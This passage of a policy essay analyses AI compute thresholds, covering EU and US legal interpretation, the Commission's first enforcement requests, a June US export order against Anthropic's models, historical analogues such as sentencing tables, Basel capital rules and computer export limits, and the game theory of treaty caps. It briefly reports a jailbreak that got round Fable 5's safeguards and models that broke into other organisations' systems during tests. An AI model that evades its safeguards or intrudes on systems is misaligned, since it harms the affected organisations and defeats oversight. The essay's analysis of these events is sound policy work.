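The EU's Court of Justice normally interprets a provision by considering its wording, its context and the objectives of the law it belongs to. EU laws have equally authoritative versions in 24 languages, so the wording alone may not settle what a provision means. This method works well when a law has one objective, but the AI Act has several, including innovation and safety.

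Suppose Alder, the imaginary company whose model was close to the American threshold, builds a smaller model. It uses 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The model exceeds the EU's threshold only if the compute used to generate the data counts. A judge focused on safety would count it, while one focused on innovation might not.

The Act's preamble names synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. A preamble isn't binding, but the Court uses it as evidence of what a law is for. On questions the preamble doesn't mention, the judges have to decide how much each objective matters, which the legislators left open.

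Federal judges in the United States usually start with the ordinary meaning of a law's text, and many distrust arguments from purpose. The Supreme Court wrote in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987) that no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs. Legislators who want safety may settle for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because their allies would not accept a lower one. A judge who extended the law to models below the threshold for the sake of safety would undo that compromise.

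This is a good argument for reading incompletely theorized agreements closely, since the wording is the only thing all the supporters accepted. It helps less when the wording leaves a question open. The ordinary meaning of "training," for example, doesn't settle whether to count discarded synthetic text, so an American judge may consider purpose as well, perhaps without saying so.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

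For forty years under *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous would accept the responsible federal agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves and can't defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous.

Courts can still learn from an agency's expertise. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term. The court then mainly checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A federal compute law that told the Commerce Secretary to define "training" would leave most of the choice to officials. If the law used the word without defining it or telling anyone to define it, judges would make the final decision on its meaning. Supporters with different purposes may care a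 great deal about which option they choose, because an agency's definition can change with the administration every four years, while a court precedent usually lasts longer.

*Loper Bright* applies to only some compute rules because it rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal law. State courts interpreting SB 53 or RAISE follow their own states' rules, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's judicial review provisions. A company can still bring a constitutional claim and may be able to argue that officials plainly exceeded their powers. But the chip controls, where American officials disagree most about purpose, are among the hardest federal rules to challenge in court.

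### A majority for every reason and against the result

Courts and agencies often decide in panels, which can go wrong in a way that a single official can't. Sunstein mentions in a footnote that strategic behaviour and the order of decisions may matter when panel members have different rationales. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied one awkward case, now known as the doctrinal paradox.

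Imagine a law that lets a three-member panel add a model to the regulated group only if it has both high capability and wide reach. The members reach these views:

| | High capability? | Wide reach? | Designate the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes directly on whether to designate the model, it decides against it by two votes to one. If it votes on each condition and then applies the law, both conditions pass by two to one and the panel must designate the model. Whoever chooses the voting procedure therefore decides the case, even though every member has reasoned correctly.

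If the panel votes on the result, the outcome matches what most members think should happen, but the panel can't give a coherent majority explanation for it. A company with a similar model would learn that most of the panel found high capability, that most found wide reach, and that the law requires nothing else, yet the model was not designated. Voting on the conditions produces usable reasons, but it designates a model that two of the three members think the law doesn't cover, and it gives those two a reason to misreport their views. The second member could block the designation by voting no on capability, which would then lose by two to one.

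If each member is equally likely to say yes or no to each condition, and all the answers are independent, the paradox would occur about 9% of the time. It requires one member who says yes to both conditions, one who says yes only to capability and one who says yes only to reach. The three members can fill these roles in six ways, out of 64 possible combinations of answers. Real members share evidence and training, so their answers won't be independent and the true rate could be quite different.

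Changing "and" to "or" changes the result. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a smaller model if either its capabilities or its impact match those of the most advanced models. A panel applying that test with the same three opinions would designate the model unanimously. This would be an incompletely theorized agreement, because the second and third members would have no reason in common. The paradox can still appear in reverse. If one member thinks the model meets only the capability condition, another only the impact condition and the third neither, the panel would reject each condition by two votes to one, even though two of the three members want to designate the model.

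### The Commission's first requests

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

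Later that month the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is much more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, had both covered the requests by 26 August.

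One set of requests went to some of the leading developers and covered how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The other set covered how companies comply with copyright law. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety and copyright, whereas Euractiv and Mondaq give that figure for the copyright requests. If Euractiv and Mondaq are right, the number of companies that had to answer questions about safety isn't public.

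Press reports also leave it unclear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, such as a chatbot, though they can be liable for a misleading answer. But requests about the underlying models have a different legal basis. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and under its *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't do so properly. Euractiv describes a gentler process, in which a company that ignores the first request gets a second one before it risks a fine for not answering. The duty to answer therefore seems to begin with the first request, even if the penalty comes later.

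Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the goal was for companies to develop, release and use AI "safely and transparently". She told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it had already been talking closely with some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests. Mätzler had found the Commission's AI Office very cooperative before August and thought the requests were more complicated than their title suggested. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have prepared their documents.

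These choices ranked the law's purposes, which the legislators hadn't done. The Commission began with model security and copyright, though it could have begun with manipulation or fundamental rights. July's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, probably influenced the choice of security. The choice of copyright gives compute thresholds a use that has little to do with catastrophe. The Commission uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide which models count as general-purpose, so this threshold now helps newspapers and musicians find out whether a company trained a model on their work.

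Article 91 limits officials somewhat, because each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose. An official who wants to know about a company's security can't just cite the Act's whole list of aims.

### From questions to penalties

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission may test a model. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the source code and parameters, and can make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the testers do. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

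The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €30 million could in principle be fined half its turnover. The small-business regulator would dislike the smaller company's exposure, though the Commission says in *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) that it takes proportionality into account for smaller companies.

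Businesses that build products on other companies' models can file complaints too. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint and later wants to drop them, it must first let the business comment. So a company with a commercial grievance can draw officials' attention to a rival's or supplier's model, even if the Act's strongest supporters in Parliament backed it for the sake of safety.

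Staffing will limit how many of these purposes the Commission can pursue at once. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. That is about two models for each of those people, not counting other work such as reviewing copyright policies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

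### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government acted much faster in June. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, to the general public. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, although the order, as the company describes it, didn't require Americans to lose access.

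The legal basis was export law. According to Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic that the models would be subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which also govern chip exports. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the department had sent the letter. These regulations can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, which is how an export rule could apply to an engineer in San Francisco. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

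The two sides' accounts are very uneven. Anthropic says that the letter cited national security without giving specifics. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It added that no tester had found a method that bypassed the safeguards broadly, and that no developer could promise perfect resistance. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models.

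Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. Its account is self-interested, and officials may have had classified evidence that they couldn't share with the company.

The government partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). In that statement, Lutnick didn't explain what the original danger was or whether Anthropic had fixed it.

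The order's purpose is unclear from this. If the worry was that a jailbroken model could help anyone attack computer systems, nationality was a strange test, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. If the aim was to deny a powerful tool to rival states, the order covered far more people than necessary, including citizens of allied countries. Officials may have used export law simply because it was available. Federal oversight of models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so an official who wants to compel a developer has to use another law, and export law treats Americans and foreigners differently. Anthropic's shutdown for all customers went further than the order required, and so came closer to what a safety regulator would have wanted.

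The partial reopening let officials decide which organisations to trust with Mythos 5, which also meant deciding which companies could use one of the best tools available. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had limited the launch of its own GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

As far as is known, the order did not rely on a compute threshold. An official with broad enough powers can act against one named model without calculating how much compute it used. This makes it easier to respond to a new danger but gives other companies little idea of what would trigger the same response.

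The Commission has a comparable emergency power. Before opening proceedings, it can order interim measures that keep a model off the European market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. That last category is broad enough to include most of the Act's aims. But the Commission must also find, at least on first impression, that the developer has broken the Act, and Anthropic doesn't mention being accused of breaking a law in its account of the June letter.

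## Did earlier rules with disputed purposes last?

The oldest compute threshold for AI models dates from 2023, so nobody knows how such a rule will hold up over decades as officials, judges and computers change. Three older numerical rules have been around longer, and people disagreed about their purposes too. American judges have used a table of prison terms since 1987. An international agreement of 1988 required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets. Western governments began limiting exports of fast computers during the Cold War.

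### A sentencing table without a theory of punishment

Before 1987, a US federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to a legal maximum, and a parole board later decided how much of it the prisoner would serve. Stephen Breyer, a judge who helped write the federal sentencing guidelines and later joined the Supreme Court, cited evidence that identical cases in the federal courts around New York could bring sentences from three to twenty years.

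Liberals and conservatives both wanted to limit this discretion. Wright explains in *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions* that liberals associated unequal sentences with discrimination by race, class and gender, while conservatives associated them with lenient judges. Senators as far apart as Edward Kennedy and Strom Thurmond sponsored the reform that became law in 1984. The two sides' aims were compatible because a rule could make sentences both more equal and longer.

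The law created a commission to write guidelines and gave it four purposes: deterrence, just punishment, rehabilitation, and incapacitation (keeping offenders where they can't commit more crimes). Many people urged the commission to put one principle first. Some wanted sentences to match what offenders deserved, and others wanted whatever sentences would most reduce crime.

Breyer explained in 1988 why the commission chose neither just deserts nor deterrence. To give offenders what they deserve, the commissioners would have had to rank crimes by seriousness, but they disagreed on the ranking. He wrote that members of such a group tend to trade, so one gets severe sentences for pollution, another gets them for the crimes he finds most repugnant, and punishments rise overall. The supporters of deterrence had no data showing how much crime a few more months in prison would prevent.

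So the U.S. Sentencing Commission started from what judges had been doing, analysing 10,000 past cases to see which facts had affected sentences. In its 1987 explanation, reprinted in the *Historical Introduction to the Guidelines Manual* (2025), the commission argued that both camps could accept this approach. People who think sentences should reflect what offenders deserve may concede that nobody knows exactly what a bank robber deserves, and people who think sentences should control crime may concede that the data are poor. Both can respect distinctions that judges and legislators have drawn over many years. The commission also thought the two philosophies led to similar sentences in most cases.

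Breyer gives the example of an armed bank robber with an earlier serious conviction. Robbery starts at level 18. The amount stolen adds two levels and the gun adds three, which makes 23. The judge looks up level 23 in the table, in the column for the robber's criminal record, and finds a range of 51 to 63 months.

The sentencing table has 43 levels, and moving up six roughly doubles the sentence, so each level adds about 12%. Neighbouring ranges also overlap. The commission hoped that lawyers would therefore have little reason to dispute whether a fraud had brought in $10,000 or $11,000. A company near a single compute threshold has much more reason to dispute which side it falls on.

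The commission also changed much of past practice. It thought judges had given probation too often for fraud, tax evasion and other economic crimes, and Congress had just required longer terms for drug offences. Kate Stith and José Cabranes, the critics whose book Wright reviews, say judges gave probation in almost half of cases before the guidelines and in fewer than 15% afterwards. The economist Reinganum's *Sentencing guidelines, judicial discretion and plea bargaining* reports the commission's estimate that the guidelines, together with a 1989 court decision upholding them, added about eight months to the average sentence.

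Wright thinks the appeal to past practice was politically wise but not honest. It let the commission avoid a philosophical argument and avoid explaining why it had raised particular sentences.

### Why did judges resist?

Many judges were hostile to the sentencing guidelines from the start, and lawsuits continued until the Supreme Court upheld the guidelines by eight votes to one. After that, most judges complied without enthusiasm. In fiscal year 1995, 66.1% of sentences fell within the guideline range, and two-thirds of those were in the bottom quarter of the range. Reinganum takes this bunching as a sign that judges would sometimes have given shorter sentences if they could.

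Judges might have resisted even if they had agreed with the commission about what punishment is for. In Reinganum's model, both want each sentence to fit the severity of the crime, but they disagree about what sentence to set because they act at different times and with different information. The defendant knows how severe the crime was and offers to plead guilty in return for a particular sentence. Accepting saves the prosecutor the cost of a trial, so the defendant can make a low offer. The commission can raise these offers by setting a high sentence for cases where a trial leaves the facts unclear. But by the time a judge sentences such a case, the bargaining is over, so the judge would choose a lower sentence.

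This result depends on who makes the offer. If the prosecutor makes it, the commission may want a lower sentence than the judge does. The model therefore shows that resistance can occur without a dispute about purpose, but judges in the 1990s may still have had one.

Stith and Cabranes do make a complaint about purpose. The guidelines allowed judges to depart from the range in unusual cases, but a judge can't easily tell what makes a case unusual without knowing what the sentence is for. Suppose a robber has lost the use of his legs since the crime. He is less likely to rob again, which matters a great deal if prison is meant to prevent crime and much less if it is meant to give him what he deserves. Leaving out a theory of punishment helped the commission finish its work, but it left judges little basis for deciding cases that didn't fit the table.

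### How *Booker* made the table advisory

The commission's decision about which facts to count caused the most serious legal trouble. It could have based sentences only on the crime the defendant was convicted of. This "charge offence" approach is simple, but it ignores how the defendant committed the crime and gives prosecutors a lot of power through their choice of charges. A "real offence" approach considers everything the defendant did, but it requires a judge to decide many disputed facts without the safeguards of a trial. Breyer described the guidelines as a compromise that started from the charge and then adjusted the sentence for facts such as the presence of a gun or the amount of money taken.

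The compromise failed in *United States v. Booker* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court case. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a drug offence after hearing that he had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, which set a sentencing range of 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge sentenced him to 360 months. The Supreme Court held that binding rules of this kind violated Booker's right to have a jury decide the facts that increased his maximum sentence.

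Five justices found the violation, and a different majority of five made the guidelines advisory as the remedy. Only Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined both majorities, so the outcome resembled the panel votes in the doctrinal paradox. Breyer, who had helped design the system, wrote the opinion on the remedy and defended what he could of it.

Judges must still calculate the range, but they then consider the purposes of punishment that Congress listed and may choose a sentence outside the range. Individual judges therefore again decide the question the commission avoided in 1987, and they can answer it differently in each case.

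Even so, the table has kept much of its influence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* reports that 51.5% of sentences fell within the range in fiscal year 2025, up from a low of 41.9% in 2022. In another 31.2% of cases, judges used their post-*Booker* freedom to sentence outside it, sometimes at the prosecutor's request. The share within the range was 76.4% in the Western District of Texas and 11.8% in the Northern District of California.

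That gap exaggerates the differences between judges, because courts near the border hear many immigration cases, where sentences usually fall within the range. The comparison with 1995 has the same weakness. Immigration made up 38% of cases in 2025, and only 29% of drug trafficking sentences fell within the range.

In November 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted the separate step in which judges considered formal departures from the sentencing guidelines. Its *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that it did so because courts had increasingly turned to the purposes and factors in the statute instead. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) still calls the guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence.

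### Eight per cent of what?

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money it can lose and still repay its depositors. If a bank makes $100 million of loans with $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders, the loans can lose 8% of their value before depositors are in danger. Shareholders expect a return on their money, so banks often prefer to use less of it.

In 1988, bank supervisors from the main financial centres, meeting in Basel, agreed on a minimum capital ratio of 8%. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, says the accord aimed both to make international banks sounder and to reduce unfair competition between banks from different countries.

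Safety and equal competition lead to different tests of success. If every bank held 4% capital, competition would be equal but banks might be fragile. If American banks held 12% and Japanese banks held 6%, the American banks would be safer but would complain about their rivals' lower costs. They did complain in the 1980s, when Japanese banks, which could operate with little capital, captured over a third of international lending.

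The 8% minimum served both aims reasonably well. It could satisfy people worried about bank failures because many banks held less capital than it required, and people worried about competition because it was the same everywhere. The supervisors settled on the figure after consultations and some preliminary testing, and the accord doesn't derive it from an estimate of how much banks might lose. They gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach it.

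The percentage applied to assets weighted by risk. A loan to a business counted in full, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and lending to the government of a rich country could count as zero. A bank with $100 million of each needed $8 million of capital for the business loans, $4 million for the mortgages and none for the government lending. These weights were crude, since a loan to a financially weak company needed no more capital than a loan to a strong one.

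The definition of capital left more room for national choices. At least half of the 8% had to be core capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. National supervisors could decide whether certain other items counted towards the rest. One was the unrealized gain on shares, meaning the profit a bank would make if it sold them. This item mattered especially to Japan, where banks held many shares bought long ago at low prices. The accord allowed banks to count 45% of the gain.

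Suppose a Japanese bank has risk-weighted assets of ¥8,000 billion and core capital of ¥400 billion. It also has shares that cost ¥400 billion and are now worth ¥1,000 billion. The unrealized gain is ¥600 billion, of which ¥270 billion counts. Its ratio is:

(400 + 270) ÷ 8,000 ≈ 8.4%

If its supervisor didn't allow such gains, the ratio would be 400 ÷ 8,000 = 5%. The bank could therefore pass in one country and fail badly in another under the same accord.

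If share prices then fall by 40%, the shares are worth ¥600 billion and the gain is ¥200 billion. Of that gain, ¥90 billion counts as capital, so the ratio drops to about 6.1%. The bank must find another ¥150 billion of capital or cut its weighted assets by 23%. Real share prices in Tokyo fell by more than 60% between the end of 1989 and August 1992. The concession that had made 8% easy for Japanese banks to accept made their capital depend on the stock market, a poor result for anyone who wanted sound banks.

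### Did everyone gain from the Basel accord?

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein saw the accord as solving a problem that supervisors shared. Each wanted safer banks after the debt crises of the early 1980s, but a country that raised its requirements alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage. A common minimum let them all raise requirements together. On this reading, safety and equal competition were more complementary than they look, because supervisors needed equal competition to make banks safer.

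Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that domestic politics mattered more than any shared gain. American politicians wanted to respond to public anger about the banks' bad foreign loans without handing business to foreign competitors. An international rule let them do this by imposing costs on foreign banks, especially Japanese ones.

The sequence of events supports part of Oatley and Nabors's argument. The United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard in January 1987, which raised the prospect that they would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan then had to weigh the proposed accord against the risk of its banks losing access to the two most important financial centres. Oatley and Nabors conclude that agreement came only after American market power had removed the option of keeping the status quo.

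A supporter's acceptable range depends on what will happen without the rule. The United States could bring the 8% capital requirement into Japan's range by making the alternative worse, without persuading Japan of anything. Kapstein also gave the Anglo-American deal an important role, so the two accounts disagree more about who benefited than about how the negotiations went. The concession Japan won on unrealized gains fits either account, since it could have been a sensible allowance for a different banking system or a way to get Japan to sign.

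The Basel minimum capital requirement is still 8%, but the rules around it have changed. In 2004 the Basel supervisors allowed large banks to use their own models to estimate risk, which gave banks a new way to reduce the assets they counted. After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors required more of the capital to be ordinary shareholders' money, added buffers on top of the 8%, and introduced a second ratio that ignores risk weights. People who thought the old rule was too weak got stricter definitions and extra requirements without renegotiating the 8% minimum.

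The rule's survival doesn't mean it worked. The Cato Institute doubts that harmonizing capital requirements achieved either of the accord's aims, or that equal competition was a desirable aim. The figure may have lasted partly because supervisors could easily change its effect.

### Computer exports and a limit that kept moving

From 1949 to March 1994, the United States and its allies used an informal group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to keep strategic goods from communist countries. American defence officials worried that fast computers would help the Soviet Union design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. Several European governments cared more about trade with the East. Computer makers wanted higher limits and especially disliked those that bound them but not their foreign competitors.

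There was some evidence for the commercial argument. In 1987, a panel of the US National Academies estimated that national-security export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and led to the loss of about 188,000 jobs in 1985. The estimate covered all such controls, not just those on computers, and did not account for the harm to security that the same sales might have caused.

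Officials had to choose a unit before they could set a limit. In the 1980s, CoCom used a "processing data rate" in millions of bits per second. In 1991 it switched to composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. For a simple machine, this was the number of operations per second adjusted for the length of the numbers involved:

adjustment = 1/3 + bits ÷ 96

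A 64-bit operation counted as one, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds, and a 16-bit operation as half. A computer that performed 300 million 32-bit operations per second therefore scored 200 Mtops, far above the general limit of 12.5 Mtops that CoCom set in 1991.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its members include Russia, one of CoCom's main targets. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods by consensus, but each government decides which sales to license. Unlike CoCom members, they can't veto each other's sales. The United States kept its own, more detailed limits for different groups of countries. The table covers the group that included China, Russia and India, and shows how much computing power a civilian buyer there could get without a licence.

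| Date of the change | Limit in Mtops | Increase over the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 73% a year. Presidents Clinton and Bush both raised it, so the trend didn't depend on one party's view of trade. Manufacturers kept putting faster processors into ordinary business machines, and officials didn't want to license every such machine.

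### Did the limits have a sound basis?

The Clinton administration relied heavily on a study by Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University when it set the 1996 limits. The study's method resembles the two-regulator model. The limit had to be high enough to exclude machines that were too common to control, and low enough to include the machines needed for important military work. As common machines got faster, the lowest workable limit rose towards the highest.

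In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, found that the study had not provided good evidence for its conclusion that the machines were uncontrollable. The study also hadn't assessed how countries of concern might use them for military purposes. The auditors pointed out that American companies' subsidiaries dominated the foreign market and had to obey American rules, which weakened the claim that buyers could easily go elsewhere.

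Congress had already tried to slow the relaxation. After reports that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, it passed a law in 1997 requiring exporters to give notice of many sales above 2,000 Mtops. Officials also had to check on the machines after delivery. The president had to wait 180 days after telling Congress before raising the notice level. At 73% growth a year, a limit suitable at the start of the wait would have been about a quarter too low by the end. In 1998, IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal exports to one of the weapons laboratories and accepted an $8.5 million fine.

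In 2000 the auditors concluded that Mtops were no longer a valid measure for controlling computing power, because a buyer could link many small computers, each below the limit, and get the performance of a large one. In 2002 they found that President Bush's justification for the 190,000 Mtops limit didn't properly assess the military uses of such computers or the consequences for American security. The official reviews therefore criticized the limits for failing to stop buyers, and presidents for relaxing them without enough analysis. These findings are consistent, since a president can fail to justify changing a control even if the control is ineffective.

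In 2006 the United States adopted a new measure, "adjusted peak performance", in line with a decision by Wassenaar members. This measure counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, then multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The initial limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). A machine without vector processors therefore reached the limit at 2.5 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.3), and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.9).

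The change made sense for people worried about weapons simulations, which often need very precise arithmetic. But AI training relies heavily on less precise formats, such as 16-bit numbers, and a chip that works only with 16-bit numbers has an adjusted peak performance of zero, however fast it is. The current chip controls use a different measure, total processing performance, which includes 16-bit calculations.

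### Lasting numbers and changing definitions

These three rules are convenient examples because their purposes were disputed and their histories are well documented. They show how such agreements can survive or change, but not how often that happens. A random sample might include many rules that legislators quietly repealed.

The 8% ratio and the sentencing table outlasted the arguments about their purposes, which no one won. Supervisors still enforce the 8% minimum, but judges can now disregard the table's range if they explain why. The practice of limiting computer exports by speed also survived, but no particular limit lasted long.

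In all three cases, much of the conflict was over what to count. Lawyers argued over whether to count drugs the jury hadn't heard about, bankers over whether to count unrealized gains, and export officials over how much weight to give calculations on short numbers. These choices could matter more than a modest change in the headline figure. Counting unrealized gains added 3.4 percentage points to the imaginary Japanese bank's ratio, and the judge's extra findings added just over eight years to Booker's sentence. The dispute over whether to count synthetic data in training compute is similar.

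Some of these rules were easier to enforce than others. Appeals courts could hold judges to the sentencing guidelines until the Supreme Court made them advisory. The Basel accord isn't a treaty, so it relied on national supervisors and on banks' need for access to foreign markets. Export controls were the hardest to enforce, because officials needed another country's cooperation to inspect a computer there, and a buyer could assemble a forbidden machine from permitted parts.

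Technical change damaged the computer limits more than the other rules. Bank robbery changed little between 1987 and 2005, and the Basel ratio still required the same 8% of a loan even as banks invented new ways to take risks. A limit of 7,000 Mtops restricted powerful machines in 1996 but would have covered common business servers a few years later. Officials had to raise that limit by an average of 73% a year, while the compute used in the largest AI training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. A training-compute threshold is much more like the old computer limits than the Basel ratio in this respect.

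## Can rival states accept the same compute limit?

Cold War export controls restricted which computers the other side could buy. A treaty limit on computing power would also bind the country that proposed it, so each government would have to want the limit enough to obey it.

Two rival states can agree to a compute limit if each would rather both obey it than neither, and if each can trust that the other is obeying. Their reasons may differ or even conflict. For example, one government may fear an accident with an advanced model, while the other mainly wants to hold its rival back.

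### Why isn't a shared preference enough?

Two hypothetical rival states, Arcadia and Belmont, each value an unrestricted race at 0 and a limit that both obey at 2. If one secretly breaks the limit while the other obeys, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −3. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies in the same position, since none can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

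Suppose Arcadia intends to comply and thinks Belmont will comply with probability p. Arcadia's expected gain is:

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

Arcadia should therefore sign only if p is above 60%. Suppose inspectors would catch two-thirds of cheating early enough for the victim to leave the agreement unharmed, so that both states get 0. Arcadia's expected gain becomes 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so it should sign if p is above a third. Inspections also make cheating less attractive, because a cheat now has a one-in-three chance of gaining 3, which is worth 1 on average, compared with 2 for complying.

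Inspections won't help if one of the states prefers the race to begin with, and that can depend on the form of the limit.

### A cap or a ratio?

Suppose Arcadia has 10 units of computing power and Belmont has 3. Under a cap of 3 units each, Arcadia would give up 7 units and lose its lead, while Belmont would give up nothing. If both states halved their computing power instead, Arcadia would still have more than three times as much as Belmont.

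| Limit | Arcadia | Belmont | Total | Arcadia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 13 | 77% |
| Cap of 3 each | 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Both cut by half | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 77% |
| Both cut by 70% | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 77% |

Someone who worries about accidents might accept any of these limits. The equal cap and the 50% cut reduce total compute by about the same amount, and if the danger comes from the largest project anyone can run, a 70% cut reduces it as much as the equal cap does. A government that wants an advantage over its rival can't be as flexible, because one state's share of compute can grow only if the other's shrinks. The equal cap would raise Belmont's share and lower Arcadia's, so Belmont would welcome it and Arcadia would reject it. Proportional cuts would leave both shares unchanged, so each state would need another reason to sign, such as saving money or avoiding an accident.

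If Arcadia's computing power grows by 50% a year and Belmont's doubles each year, Belmont will catch up in a little over four years. Arcadia then has a reason to propose a freeze at the current levels of 10 and 3, and Belmont has a reason to refuse. If both governments care only about their advantage over each other, they would both want the freeze only if Arcadia expected Belmont to catch up and Belmont expected to fall further behind. Their agreement would be spurious unanimity, because at least one of them must be wrong.

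The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Japan keep about three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain kept. Japan came to resent the ratio, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

### A draft treaty that bans large training runs

Proposals for a treaty limit on training compute date from about the same time as Executive Order 14110. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

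Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI's Technical Governance Team present a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would make it illegal to train such a model again.

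For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government would have to report the plan in advance and open the code and data to an international technical body. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no approval. Developers could also keep training models that existed before the treaty, but only up to 10^23 FLOP per run.

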